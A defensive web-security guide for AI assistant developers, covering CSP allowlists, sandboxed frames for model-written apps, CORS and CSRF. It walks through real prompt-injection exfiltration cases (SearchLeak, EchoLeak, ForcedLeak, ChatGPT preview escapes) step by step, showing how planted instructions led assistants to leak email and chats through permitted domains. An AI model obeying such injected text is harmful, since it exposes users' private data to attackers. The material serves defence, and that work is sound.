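An entry in a policy can include a path. A developer who wants to allow drawings from Google Docs but not forms could permit https://docs.google.com/drawings/ and nothing else on that host. The browser checks the path of the first address it requests, but after a redirect it checks only the scheme, host and port. An attacker who finds an open redirect on any permitted domain can therefore use it to reach Google's forms. W3C made this exception for privacy, since a hostile page could otherwise try policies with different paths and learn from the blocked requests where another site had redirected a visitor. Mozilla tests that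 Firefox follows the exception by redirecting a script to a path the policy does not permit and expecting it to load.

### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data through another Microsoft domain that its policy allowed. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot's search page for companies. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has since fixed it.

The attacker sent the victim a link to Microsoft's real search page with a search already filled in. The domain was Microsoft's, so filters that look for dangerous links were unlikely to block it. As soon as the page opened, it passed the search text to Copilot, which treated it as an instruction even though the victim had typed nothing. The instruction was to find an email and write an HTML image tag with the email's subject line in the image address.

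Microsoft guarded against HTML in answers by wrapping the output in a code block, which makes the browser display tags as text instead of acting on them. But the page added the code block only after the model had finished. Until then, it inserted the raw HTML as it streamed, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the code block was added. If the page had opened the code block before the first token, or escaped each piece of text on arrival, the browser would never have created the image.

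The CSP blocked requests to the attacker's server but allowed requests to *.bing.com. Bing has a feature that takes the address of a picture and searches for similar ones. The image tag called that feature with an address on the attacker's server that had the subject line in its path. Bing's server fetched the address to analyse the picture, and the subject line appeared in the attacker's log. Such a leak can be serious because many services put login codes in subject lines.

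Varonis calls each of the three flaws necessary to the attack. The CSP flaw was the easiest to predict, because Ravia's 2025 list already contained *.bing.com and EchoLeak had shown that a permitted Microsoft service could fetch a URL for an attacker. Fixing the fault in Teams did not address other services with the same ability.

### Auditing a list

Varonis recommends reviewing every permitted domain for server-side fetches. The other cases add three more checks, which gives four questions for each entry:

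1. Who can publish there? For a wildcard, this means every subdomain it covers. If customers or the public can put files or programs on any of them, an attacker can too.
2. Does any service on the domain fetch or store an address that it receives? Features that fetch include link previews, image resizing, translation and search by image. Features that store include forms, visitor statistics and request logs. If the documentation is unclear, the developer can give the feature an address on a test server and see whether a request arrives, and from where.
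3. Who owns the registration, and when does it expire? If nobody at the company can say why a domain is on the list, it should come off.
4. Would a narrower host do? One exact host is safer than a wildcard. A path helps less, because of the rule on redirects, and because the browser ignores everything after the question mark when it compares paths. That is where forms and statistics services usually look for data.

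PentesterLab (2025) points to CSP Bypass Search, a site that checks a pasted policy for known bypasses. It can save time, but if a service has no known bypass, that may only mean nobody has looked for one. After finding a data leak through images in the note-taking product Notion, PromptArmor advised the company to prevent attackers from using its image server as an open redirect. CSP limits such redirects to other domains on the list, so a developer with little time should first check whether any allowed service fetches URLs on request.

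Suppose the mail assistant's team wants to show more pictures and proposes this list:

```
img-src 'self'
  https://*.cloudfront.net
  https://docs.google.com
  https://*.bing.com
  https://www.gravatar.com
  https://assistant-launch.example
```

The last domain is an invented one, which a marketing agency registered for the product's launch.

| Entry | Why the team wants it | What the audit finds | Decision |
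|---|---|---|---|
| *.cloudfront.net | The company keeps its illustrations there | Any Amazon customer can publish on a subdomain | Permit only the company's own CloudFront host |
| docs.google.com | Users paste drawings into their mail | Forms on the same host store data from a single request | Remove; show a link to the drawing |
| *.bing.com | Thumbnails for web searches | Search by image has fetched outside addresses, and other Bing links redirect | Remove; the server copies thumbnails when it runs the search |
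| www.gravatar.com | Senders' profile pictures | In 2017 it accepted the address of a substitute picture | Remove; the server fetches each picture before the model runs |
| assistant-launch.example | Pictures in old announcements | The agency owns the registration, and its contract has ended | Remove; move the pictures to the app's server |

Gravatar is the least obvious of the five. The leak at GitHub worked only because the policy allowed both www.gravatar.com and wp.com, since Gravatar redirected the browser to a proxy on wp.com. If GitHub had allowed only www.gravatar.com, the browser would have blocked the redirect. It would also have blocked harmless substitute images, and a developer investigating the broken images might well have fixed them by adding wp.com.

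The CloudFront entry passes the audit, but the team can make it unnecessary by having CloudFront deliver the illustrations under the app's own host name. The policy then goes back to img-src 'self'. The team needs to ask the same four questions about 'self'. If a developer later gives app.assistant.example a thumbnail maker that accepts any address, the assistant will have the same flaw as Teams.

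### Checking addresses outside the policy

Several companies responded to these leaks by checking the URLs in a model's output before it reaches the browser. This check can also cover links, which a CSP cannot.

Salesforce's check is called Trusted URLs. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates its enforcement for AI agents to 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), this stops agents from sending output to any address that is not on a trusted list. Each customer's administrators maintain the list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that they can use wildcards and choose which CSP directives each entry applies to, and that an entry applies across the customer's whole Salesforce system,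 not only to its agents. An administrator who permits a domain so that a dashboard can show a chart therefore also permits it for the agent. The list needs the same audit as the policy, because the check would also have passed my-salesforce-cms.com if somebody had listed it.

Microsoft's link filter in EchoLeak had a different fault. It matched only one of the several ways to write a link in Markdown. A developer can avoid this by applying the check after the parser has turned the answer into links and images. By then every notation has produced the same kind of element with an address attached, so one rule covers them all.

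Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* found that url_safe, the OpenAI server check for ChatGPT mentioned earlier, always approved addresses on bing.com. Bing gives each page in its search results a bing.com address that redirects to the real page. The researchers used these addresses for their own sites that Bing had indexed. The check approved them, and ChatGPT displayed the images. A CSP that permitted only bing.com would have blocked the images at the redirect. Each of these Bing addresses leads to one fixed page, so a model could leak data only by choosing among many of them. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024 and was still asking for updates in March 2025. OpenAI had not fixed it when Tenable published.

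The case study of EchoLeak recommends that a checker follow redirects and verify where they lead. However, the checker can discover a redirect only by requesting the address, and if the model has put private data in it, the request sends that data to the server. The checker should make the request only if the first host is on the allowlist, then read the destination from the reply and stop if it is not permitted.

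The study also suggests removing the query string, the part of a URL after the question mark. That would have stopped the published versions of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Superhuman attack, which all put the data or the attacker's URL there. It would have done little against ForcedLeak, because the attacker owned the domain and could have moved the data into the path. Many legitimate images also stop working without their query strings.

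GitHub's solution for Gravatar was a signed proxy. GitHub's server had the address of every profile picture before it built the page, so it could attach a signature, a code computed from the address with a secret key. The proxy fetches an address only if the signature matches. In the attacks that Cure53 tried, the stolen text became part of the address inside the victim's browser, so the resulting address had no valid signature. GitHub could then remove all of Gravatar's domains from img-src.

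A language model changes this, because its answer passes through the server before it reaches the browser. If the server signs every image address in the answer, it also signs any address that contains stolen data. Signing protects the user only if the server signs addresses before the model runs, which is one way to build the stricter proxy described earlier.

*EchoLeak* rates eight defences against the steps of the attack and marks three as closing the route through Teams: a list of permitted addresses, a strict CSP and a signed proxy. The ratings are theoretical, and the study proposes a stricter address list and a stricter CSP than Copilot had. Copilot's CSP already limited content to a list of permitted domains, but the list included Teams. A signed proxy that follows the rule above does not depend on anyone's judgement of a domain, so it is better for a product that has to show external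 images.

The mail assistant shows none, but its answers contain links, and the same rule works for them. Its server collects the web addresses in the emails before it calls the model. The page then makes a link in the answer clickable only if its address exactly matches one of those, and shows any other address as plain text. A hostile email can still supply a link to the attacker's site, but the model cannot add the user's data to it.

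## Displaying HTML and apps written by the model

A sanitiser strips every script from the model's answer, so it can't be used when the answer is supposed to be a program. Many assistants now write small web pages on request, such as charts, calculators and games, and run them beside the conversation. Suppose a user of the mail assistant asks for a page that plots the rent increases in their landlord's emails, with a slider for the years. The page needs scripts to work, and it contains figures from the user's mail.

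The model wrote that page after reading email from strangers, so the team should treat the page's code as an attacker's code that already contains some of the user's private data. A sandboxed frame on a separate origin keeps the code away from the user's login and the rest of the mailbox. A CSP inside the frame stops the code from sending the rent figures to another server.

### What a sandboxed frame may do

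An iframe is an HTML element that displays one page inside another. If the developer adds the sandbox attribute, the browser switches off scripts, forms, popups and much else in the embedded page. It also gives the page an opaque origin, which matches no other origin, not even that of a second copy of the same page. The developer can restore individual abilities by listing permissions in the attribute.

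| Permission | What the embedded page may then do |
|---|---|
| allow-scripts | Run JavaScript |
| allow-same-origin | Keep the origin it would have outside the sandbox, along with that origin's cookies and storage |
| allow-forms | Submit forms |
| allow-popups | Open new windows, which remain under the sandbox's restrictions |
| allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox | Open new windows without those restrictions, if it also has allow-popups |
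| allow-top-navigation | Send the whole browser tab to another address |

An interactive app needs allow-scripts. Adding allow-same-origin can undo the isolation, as happened in Open WebUI, a platform for running AI models on one's own machines. The flaw, CVE-2026-45303, was in a view that displayed HTML from a chat in a frame with allow-scripts, allow-forms and allow-same-origin. Open WebUI's own page had put the HTML there, so the frame kept Open WebUI's origin. A script in the chat could therefore read the surrounding page's local storage, where web apps often keep access tokens. The security company Rapid7 describes the sandbox as "largely nullified", since it blocked only a few things, such as alert boxes. Version 0.6.5 fixed the flaw.

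A script with the parent page's origin can edit the parent page, so it can remove the sandbox attribute from its own frame and reload itself without the sandbox's restrictions.

If the embedded page comes from a different origin, allow-same-origin restores only that origin, so the page still cannot access the parent page. Some products use the permission this way so that apps can save data. The embedded page should have its own registered domain, because a subdomain such as previews.assistant.example could still receive the assistant's same-site cookies. The mail assistant uses a second invented domain, assistant-previews.example, which sets no cookies and holds no user data.

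### A policy for the frame

The sandbox attribute does not restrict ordinary network requests, so a script in the frame could still leak the rent figures through an image address. The frame's policy must therefore restrict images and connections as strictly as the main page's does. It must also allow 'unsafe-inline', because the model writes scripts directly into the HTML and they won't run without it. Allowing this on the main page would be a serious mistake, but it is acceptable in the frame because the frame is meant to run untrusted code.

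An iframe whose HTML is in its srcdoc attribute inherits the parent page's policy. On the mail assistant's page, the inherited nonce rule would stop every app from running. An iframe that loads its page from another server gets the policy that server sends.

Willison found that a developer can avoid needing a second domain by putting a CSP in a meta tag at the top of the frame's HTML, before any of the model's code. The browser keeps enforcing the policy even if later scripts tamper with the tag. But a srcdoc frame inherits the main page's policy, which the tag can only tighten, so the method works there only if the main page already permits inline scripts. Using a second domain is better than giving up the main page's nonce to permit them.

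### Claude Artifacts

Anthropic's Claude runs the apps it writes, called Artifacts, in a sandboxed frame with a CSP. According to Willison, the sandbox and CSP together restrict an app's use of browser storage and its requests to outside servers. These restrictions can confuse users. In 2024 he came across someone who could not build an artifact that analysed images, although Claude itself could analyse them, because the CSP prevented the artifact's code from calling any model's API.

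In June 2025 Anthropic let artifacts call Claude through a single function that takes a prompt and returns the answer, both as strings. It revised the mechanism a month later. Users of these apps must sign in, and Anthropic counts the prompts against their allowance rather than the app author's. One function with simple inputs is much easier to check than general network access, but a stranger's app could still use up a visitor's allowance, so the function needs its own rate limit.

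A frame also lets the parent page change the policy partway through a conversation, because it can reload the frame alone. In a 2026 experiment by Willison, the frame reported each blocked connection to the parent, which asked the user whether to permit that domain and then refreshed the frame with a new policy. This interrupts people less than asking about every image, but they still have to judge unfamiliar domains, and refusing may break the app they asked for.

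### Apps that declare the domains they need

Assistants also embed apps by outside companies, such as a search form for holiday cottages. These apps need to reach their own servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, has an extension for embedding these apps, called MCP Apps. Morph's *MCP Apps* lists the extension's 26 January 2026 version as stable.

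The app's server supplies the HTML and lists of the domains it needs. The host, meaning the assistant that displays the app, turns the lists into a CSP for a sandboxed frame. Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* and a copy of the specification on Glama give these rules:

| List | Directives it sets | If the app leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| connectDomains | connect-src | No connections |
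| resourceDomains | script-src, style-src, img-src, font-src, media-src | No outside files |
| frameDomains | frame-src | No embedded pages |
| baseUriDomains | base-uri | Same origin only |

The defaults are sensible, but resourceDomains is coarse. An app that needs one font from a domain also gets permission to request images from it, which lets the app send data there. The lists may also contain wildcards, which carry the risks described in the previous section. A larger limitation is that the app's developer writes the lists. They protect users when someone injects malicious text into a legitimate app, but a malicious app can list the attacker's server. In that case the lists help only if the host reads them before accepting the app.

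Some APIs accept requests only from origins on an allowlist, so an app that calls one needs a predictable origin. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* tells developers to request this origin in a separate field. According to the documentation of mcp-use, a framework for building these apps, Claude forms the origin from a hash of the app server's full address, followed by .claudemcpcontent.com. Apps from different servers therefore do not share an origin.

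ChatGPT implements the same standard. OpenAI's *Reference* recommends the standard's fields by default and says OpenAI will keep supporting the Apps SDK, its earlier toolkit. The Apps SDK format has an extra list, redirect_domains. In *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that every link out of an app triggered a warning, and a reply pointed to this list. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* was calling these interfaces "plugin UI".

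Developers have had trouble with the change of format. In *MCP Apps open standard migration*, a February 2026 forum post, one developer reported that a published app's files did not appear until the older list was added alongside the standard one. Another, in *View CSPs not sourced anymore for apps published in store*, found that ChatGPT returned no policy for a published app that had declared one. Under the standard's defaults, a missing list breaks the app without exposing anybody, but developers should still test the published version as well as the local one.

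### A frame inside the frame

In February 2026 ChatGPT gained a preview for HTML in code blocks. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) summarises what the security company Check Point found in the preview. It ran in two nested sandboxed frames, and ChatGPT asked the user before it let the page contact an outside server. But the sandbox allowed popups and let them escape its restrictions. To control them, ChatGPT replaced the browser's function for opening windows with a version that asked for approval.

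Every frame has its own copy of the browser's functions. Check Point's Alexey Bukhteyev noticed that a previewed page could create another frame inside itself and call the original function from there. This opened a new window outside the sandbox and also bypassed Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's connections to the web.

The attack could arrive in a prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured for others. Duggan reports that the window opened without a click in the ChatGPT Classic desktop app, so a malicious custom GPT could send the whole chat history to an attacker while the user talked to it. The window kept ChatGPT's icon, and the attacker could give it a title such as "ChatGPT update" and offer malware as a download. In The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User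 Interaction* (2026), Check Point's head of research, Eli Smadja, blames the surrounding application rather than the model.

OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed both popup permissions from the outer frame. The removal also applies to any frame created inside the outer one, because a nested frame cannot have a permission that its parent lacks. The replaced function had worked only when the untrusted page called it.

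Removing only the permission for popups to escape the sandbox would not have stopped the leak. A sandboxed popup still sends a request to a server, and its URL can contain the conversation. The frame's CSP does not check that request, because opening a window is navigation.

### A message the main page trusted

A month later the security company Parameter took over ChatGPT accounts through the same preview, this time without breaking out of the frame. Goyal (2026) explains in *Do the Math* that the preview ran on a separate origin and could not read the page around it. Frames on different origins can still exchange messages through a browser function called postMessage. The browser delivers messages from any sender, so the receiving page has to check where each one came from.

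Parameter's shared chat contained an interactive graph and a preview. To draw the graph, ChatGPT's main page loaded a maths library called MathLive, which also began listening for messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking who sent them. One kind of message could replace the keyboard's layout with HTML. The preview sent such a message, and MathLive inserted the HTML into ChatGPT's page through innerHTML. MathLive's code passed the HTML through a function that looked like a sanitiser but only marked it as trusted, which is the weakness of Trusted Types described earlier.

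The inserted HTML created a new frame with ChatGPT's origin and no sandbox. ChatGPT's CSP blocked inline scripts there but allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube endpoint copied part of the request into a response that browsers accept as a script, even when it rejected the request as invalid, so the attacker could put the script in the URL. Anyone auditing script-src needs to check every permitted domain for such endpoints.

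The script ran with the victim's login. In Parameter's test it listed the victim's conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to the researchers' server. The victim had to open a shared link and click Preview once. In a later version the preview opened by itself, and the script ran after about four and a half seconds.

According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI gave the flaw its most serious rating and fixed it within eight days. OpenAI paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers cheap for a flaw this serious.

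The Hacker News calls the YouTube step a workaround rather than the cause, since a preview that can put HTML into the main page is dangerous in any case. Still, a stricter policy would have limited the damage. The mail assistant's page runs only scripts with a nonce, so the attacker could have injected HTML but not run scripts. Its trusted-types directive would also have stopped MathLive from registering its own function. A developer who wanted graphs would have had to add that function to the directive's list, and reading it first would have shown that it did not sanitize its input.

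### A frame for the mail assistant

The assistant's page embeds previews like this:

```
<iframe src="https://assistant-previews.example/frame"
        sandbox="allow-scripts"></iframe>
```

Only the `frame-src` directive in the main page's policy changes, from `frame-src 'none'` to `frame-src https://assistant-previews.example`. This lets the frame load and limits where it can navigate afterwards. Without that limit, a script could leak data by sending its own frame to an attacker's address, because the frame's own policy does not cover navigation. Browsers check the parent's `frame-src` when a frame navigates, and the team should confirm this in each browser it supports.

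The previews server sends this policy, again as a single line:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  sandbox allow-scripts;
  default-src 'none';
  script-src 'unsafe-inline';
  style-src 'unsafe-inline';
  img-src data:;
  base-uri 'none';
  form-action 'none';
  frame-ancestors https://app.assistant.example;
  webrtc 'block'
```

The sandbox directive repeats the restrictions of the sandbox attribute, in case a developer forgets the attribute or someone opens the address in its own tab. Browsers ignore this directive in a meta tag. The policy requires images to be embedded in the page as data. It also blocks charting libraries loaded from public servers, which many model-written apps use. The team can host one library on the previews domain and add its exact address to script-src.

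The server always returns the same short page. Its script waits for a message, checks that the sender's origin is https://app.assistant.example, and replaces the page's contents with the HTML in the message. The assistant's page accepts only a number in return, the height that the preview needs. It cannot identify the preview by origin, because messages from every sandboxed frame with an opaque origin have the origin null, so it checks that the message came from the window of the frame it created. It also checks that the number is within a sensible range. The team also has to find every other message listener on the page, including those that libraries add.

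None of this prevents a preview from showing the user false information. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* (2026) describes LLMShare, a campaign that Push Security disclosed in May 2026. Attackers published shared ChatGPT pages that sent people to fake downloads of OpenAI's app. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), from Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team, shows one such page, with a notice that the web version was unavailable because of heavy traffic. The assistant's page therefore puts a labelled border around each preview, outside the frame, where the model's code cannot alter it.

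The frame has only allow-scripts. The team withholds the other permissions for these reasons:

| Permission withheld | Reason | What apps lose |
|---|---|---|
| allow-same-origin | If somebody later moved previews to the app's own origin, it would recreate the Open WebUI flaw | Saved data between visits |
| allow-popups | A new window's address can carry mail to any server | Links that open in a new tab |
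| allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox | It would give an attacker an unrestricted window that looks like part of the assistant | Ordinary websites opened from the app |
| allow-forms | A fake login form could submit a password if someone loosened form-action | Form submission |
| allow-top-navigation | An app could replace the assistant with a copy of its login page | Links that replace the assistant's page |
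| allow-downloads | An app could offer malware as an update | Exported files |

Withholding allow-forms is the choice most likely to puzzle a developer. Text boxes and buttons still work, but the browser cancels a form's submission before the submit event fires. A calculator that relies on that event does nothing when the user presses Enter. Developers should instruct the model to use ordinary buttons instead.

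## Setting CORS rules for a model API

The mail assistant's page and its API have different origins, so the page can read the API's answers only if CORS permits it. CORS headers can only relax the same-origin policy, so an API is most closed to other websites' scripts when it sends none.

Most developers first encounter CORS as an error in the browser's console, and the quickest fix is to allow every origin. Langflow, a popular platform for building AI agents, allowed every origin by default, which helped attackers take over Langflow servers through malicious web pages.

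### Simple requests, preflights and credentials

WHATWG bases the rules on what an ordinary HTML form can do. The browser sends a request without a preflight if its method is GET, HEAD or POST and the script has set no headers beyond a short list. Developers call this a simple request. The list allows the Content-Type header, which names the format of the data, only for the three formats a form can produce, one of which is plain text. A request needs a preflight if its Content-Type is JSON or it has an Authorization header, where programs usually put an access token, because the list allows neither.

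The preflight uses the OPTIONS method and never carries cookies, even when the request that follows does. A login check that also covers OPTIONS requests therefore rejects every preflight, and the page stops working. The reply must have a success status, such as 200 or 204, and permit the origin, the method and any unusual headers.

A credentialed request is one that carries the user's cookies or another stored login. For a cross-origin request, the script has to ask for this, and the browser then applies stricter rules to the response. Suppose the app page sends a credentialed request to the API:

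| Access-Control-Allow-Origin | Access-Control-Allow-Credentials | Can the page read the response? |
|---|---|---|
| https://app.assistant.example | true | Yes |
| * | true | No: the wildcard does not work with credentials |
| https://app.assistant.example | missing | No |
| https://app.assistant.example | True | No: the value must be in lower case |
| https://app.assistant.example/ | true | No: an origin has no slash at the end |

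The wildcard also stops working in the headers that list permitted methods and request headers when a request includes credentials. WHATWG calls sharing credentialed responses "rather unsafe", because the server acts with the user's authority on a request that another site's script created.

Browsers send simple requests without a preflight, so the server may have finished the work by the time the browser checks the response. The code in *Middleware*, from the documentation of the Python web API framework FastAPI, shows that the CORS component passes any request other than a preflight to the application first and adds its headers when the response begins. If the origin is not permitted, the component only leaves out one header. The browser console then reports a blocked request, even though the model has run and the operator pays for the answer.

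### The configuration for api.assistant.example

The assistant's API uses FastAPI, and its CORS settings are short:

```
ORIGINS = ["https://app.assistant.example"]

app.add_middleware(
    CORSMiddleware,
    allow_origins=ORIGINS,
    allow_methods=["GET", "POST"],
    allow_headers=["Content-Type"],
    allow_credentials=True,
    expose_headers=["Retry-After"],
    max_age=600,
)
```

FastAPI compares the request's origin with each allowed origin character for character. The page uses GET to load old conversations and POST to send questions, and it needs the Content-Type header to send JSON.

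The API permits credentials because it uses a cookie for login. An API without a cookie login should leave credentials off, which is FastAPI's default. LangChain's tools for running agents have a similar setting and also leave credentials off, "to avoid accidentally exposing secured endpoints to untrusted sites". Any website may read the assistant's public status report without a login, so the team serves it from a separate host with a wildcard origin and no credentials.

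The expose_headers line lets the page read Retry-After, the header that gives the wait time for a caller over its rate limit. Scripts can read only a few response headers from another origin unless the server lists more. The 429 response that refuses the request also needs the CORS headers. If a gateway in front of the API sends it without them, the page's script gets a network error and cannot show the user what happened.

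The max_age setting lets the browser reuse a preflight response for ten minutes instead of the default five seconds, so most questions avoid an extra round trip. If the team removes an origin from the list, browsers may keep sending that origin's requests for up to ten minutes, but they still check each response, so the removed origin can no longer read any of them.

The header `Vary: Origin` tells caches to store a separate copy of a response for each requesting origin. Without it, a cache could store a response that permits one origin and serve it to a page on another, which would then fail to read it. FastAPI adds the header to preflight responses and to responses to permitted origins, but not to responses to refused ones, so a cache could store a refused response and serve it to the app page. The team therefore adds the header to every response, and marks answers that contain mail so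 that no cache stores them.

### The exchange for a permitted and a refused origin

When the user asks a question, the browser first sends this preflight:

```
OPTIONS /v1/questions
Origin: https://app.assistant.example
Access-Control-Request-Method: POST
Access-Control-Request-Headers: content-type
```

The API replies:

```
200 OK
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://app.assistant.example
Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true
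Access-Control-Allow-Methods: GET, POST
Access-Control-Allow-Headers: Accept, Accept-Language,
  Content-Language, Content-Type
Access-Control-Max-Age: 600
Vary: Origin
```

FastAPI adds the three extra request headers on its own, and they are harmless because scripts may send them anyway. The browser now sends the question with the user's cookie:

```
POST /v1/questions
Origin: https://app.assistant.example
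Content-Type: application/json
Cookie: session=...
```

The response carries the answer and these headers:

```
200 OK
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://app.assistant.example
Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true
Access-Control-Expose-Headers: Retry-After
Vary: Origin
```

Now suppose the user visits https://letters.example, an invented hostile site, and a script there tries to send the same JSON. The preflight differs only in its Origin line. The reply is:

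```
400 Bad Request
Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true
Access-Control-Allow-Methods: GET, POST
Access-Control-Allow-Headers: Accept, Accept-Language,
  Content-Language, Content-Type
Access-Control-Max-Age: 600
Vary: Origin
```

The line about credentials looks alarming, but it has no effect without Access-Control-Allow-Origin, which is missing. The browser never sends the question.

The hostile script can try again with the JSON labelled as plain text. This makes it a simple request, which the browser sends without a preflight request. If the API parses the body as JSON regardless of its Content-Type header, and the browser includes the user's cookie, the model will process a prompt that the user never sent. The script cannot read the response, but the attack can still succeed if the prompt tells the model to delete mail or send a reply.

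### Forged requests

Security engineers call this attack cross-site request forgery (CSRF). CORS does not prevent it, so the API needs protection of its own.

A cookie's SameSite setting controls whether the browser attaches the cookie to requests that come from other sites. With Strict, it never does. With Lax, it does so only when the user goes to the address directly, for example by clicking a link. With None, it attaches the cookie to requests from any site, and the cookie must also be marked Secure, which limits it to https. The assistant's API sets its login cookie like this:

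```
Set-Cookie: session=...; Secure; HttpOnly; SameSite=Strict; Path=/
```

`SameSite=Strict` works here because the app and the API are on the same site, even though their origins differ. It withholds the cookie when someone follows a link from another site, but people don't follow links to the API itself. `HttpOnly` stops scripts from reading the cookie. The `Set-Cookie` line has no `Domain` attribute, so the browser sends the cookie only to the API's host.

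An API that has to use SameSite=Lax cookies must never run the model in response to a GET request, because a link on any website could then send the model a question under the user's login. SearchLeak, described earlier, began with this kind of link.

Even Strict does nothing about the forgotten blog at blog.assistant.example, which is on the same site. To stop requests from there, the API checks where each request came from before doing any work:

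```
@app.middleware("http")
async def refuse_other_origins(request, call_next):
    if request.method not in ("GET", "HEAD", "OPTIONS"):
        if request.headers.get("origin") not in ORIGINS:
            return Response(status_code=403)
    return await call_next(request)
```

According to WHATWG, browsers include the Origin header in every request whose method is neither GET nor HEAD, including those from ordinary forms. A hostile page can use its referrer policy, which controls how much browsers disclose about where a request came from, to make a form send the value null, but it cannot make the form send the app's origin. The API rejects null and any other value that is not on its list.

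The API also accepts questions only as application/json, so any question from another origin needs a preflight. It permits one format instead of banning the three that forms can send, because WHATWG lets browsers send other formats without a preflight in a few cases.

Services whose page and API are on different sites need SameSite=None instead of Strict or Lax, so they need another safeguard. This is usually a secret value that the server gives to its own page and expects back with each request. A hostile page cannot read the value unless the CORS rules allow it. Obsidian Security, which found the Langflow flaw, prefers to send the long-lived credential that renews a login in the Authorization header instead of a cookie. Browsers never add that header to another site's requests automatically, which prevents forgery. But the page's script then has to hold the credential, and an injected script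 could copy it. Script injection seems more likely than forgery on a page that displays a model's output, so the assistant keeps its HttpOnly cookie.

### Keeping the provider's API key out of the browser

The assistant's server calls an outside provider, which charges for each token the model processes and identifies the caller by an API key. To save time, a developer can skip the server and have the page's script call the provider directly, with the key in the script. Anyone who opens the page can then read the key in the browser's developer tools. Encoding the key or splitting it up does not help, because the browser has to rebuild it before sending it.

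The provider's CORS rules cannot protect an API key that a company puts in its web page. If the rules block the app's origin, the page does not work, but a thief can still copy the key and use it from a program that ignores CORS. The key identifies the company, not the user, so all the thief's requests are billed to the company and count against its rate limit.

Some API keys let their holder do more than use the model. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains that a Langflow key has all the permissions of the person who created it. On a single-user installation, that person is always an administrator.

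The page should call the company's own server, which adds the key after checking the user's login and rate limit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56277* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a server that kept its credentials out of the browser but used them for anyone. Flowise, another platform for building AI applications, had a restrictive CORS policy by default, but its text-to-speech endpoint sent a wildcard regardless. Any web page could make a visitor's browser call that endpoint, and Flowise would generate speech with its stored credentials. The request needed none of the visitor's cookies, so the browser's rule against wildcards with credentials did not apply. Version 3.1.2 fixed the flaw, which INCIBE rates 6.9 out of 10 for severity.

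### Langflow

People use Langflow to build AI agents by connecting components on a screen. Its workspaces often hold keys for model providers, databases and company accounts, so whoever controls the server can reach those services. In July 2025 Obsidian Security reported a chain of weaknesses, now numbered CVE-2025-34291, that gave an attacker control of the server when a logged-in user opened a malicious web page.

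By default, Langflow accepted requests with credentials from any origin. At first this did not seem to be enough for an attack. The cookie holding the user's access token was set to Lax, so the browser left it out of other sites' scripted requests. Since version 1.5, most endpoints had also required an API key, or the access token in the Authorization header. But Langflow had a second cookie, which the page used to get a new access token when the old one expired. This refresh cookie was set to None and lasted up to a week. The attack used it as follows:

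1. The hostile page sent a request to Langflow's refresh endpoint, and the browser attached the refresh cookie. The endpoint checked nothing else.
2. Langflow returned a new access token, with CORS headers that let the hostile page read it.
3. The page put the access token in an Authorization header and called an endpoint that checks users' Python code.
4. To check the code, that endpoint ran part of it, so the attacker's commands ran on the server.

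Until March 2025 the last endpoint required no login, and attackers used it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Langflow fixed this by requiring a login, which became the only barrier between a stranger and a feature that runs code. The cross-origin attack also reached servers inside company networks, because the request came from an employee's own browser.

Step 2 succeeded, even though browsers reject a literal wildcard on a credentialed request, because Langflow uses FastAPI's CORS component. When a developer permits all origins and turns on credentials, the component responds to such a request by copying the request's own origin into Access-Control-Allow-Origin instead of sending the wildcard. The browser then receives the same response as if the developer had listed the attacker's website by name. This behaviour is deliberate, and a test in Starlette, the library that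 supplies the component, checks that a request with a cookie gets the caller's exact origin in the reply when the allowed origins are set to a wildcard.

Step 3 depended on the same kind of substitution. Under the Fetch standard, a wildcard in the list of permitted request headers does not cover Authorization. But Langflow permitted all headers, and with that setting FastAPI's CORS component replies with whatever headers the preflight asks for, including Authorization, instead of a wildcard.

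Browsers reject a wildcard origin for requests with credentials so that developers have to choose which sites may use a visitor's login. A framework that replaces the wildcard with the requesting site's origin removes that choice. It would be safer if the framework refused to start when a wildcard is combined with credentials. However, FastAPI allows no origins and no credentials by default, and Langflow's developers had changed both settings.

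*CVE-2025-34291 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists a severity of 9.4 out of 10, which the security company VulnCheck assigned under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system. GitLab's *CVE-2025-34291* (2025) lists 8.8 under the older version 3.1. The lower score is based on an attacker who already has an account and needs nothing from the victim. The higher score fits the attack better because it is based on an attacker without an account and a victim who does something ordinary, such as opening a page.

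The flaw affects versions up to 1.6.9. GitLab lists 1.7.0 as the fix, but Langflow withdrew that release because users who upgraded could not see their existing projects, so 1.7.1 is the first usable fixed version. However, 1.7.1 is no longer safe to run. The security company Corgea lists 29 further Langflow flaws, published on 29 October 2026, and advises upgrading to at least 1.12.9.

Langflow has changed its refresh cookie's default to SameSite=Lax, but its documentation still lists allowing any origin, with credentials, as the default CORS setting, and warns operators that this is a risk. It also tells operators whose page and server are on different sites to set the refresh cookie back to None. Operators who do this should replace the wildcard with exact origins at the same time, or they may restore the conditions for the attack.

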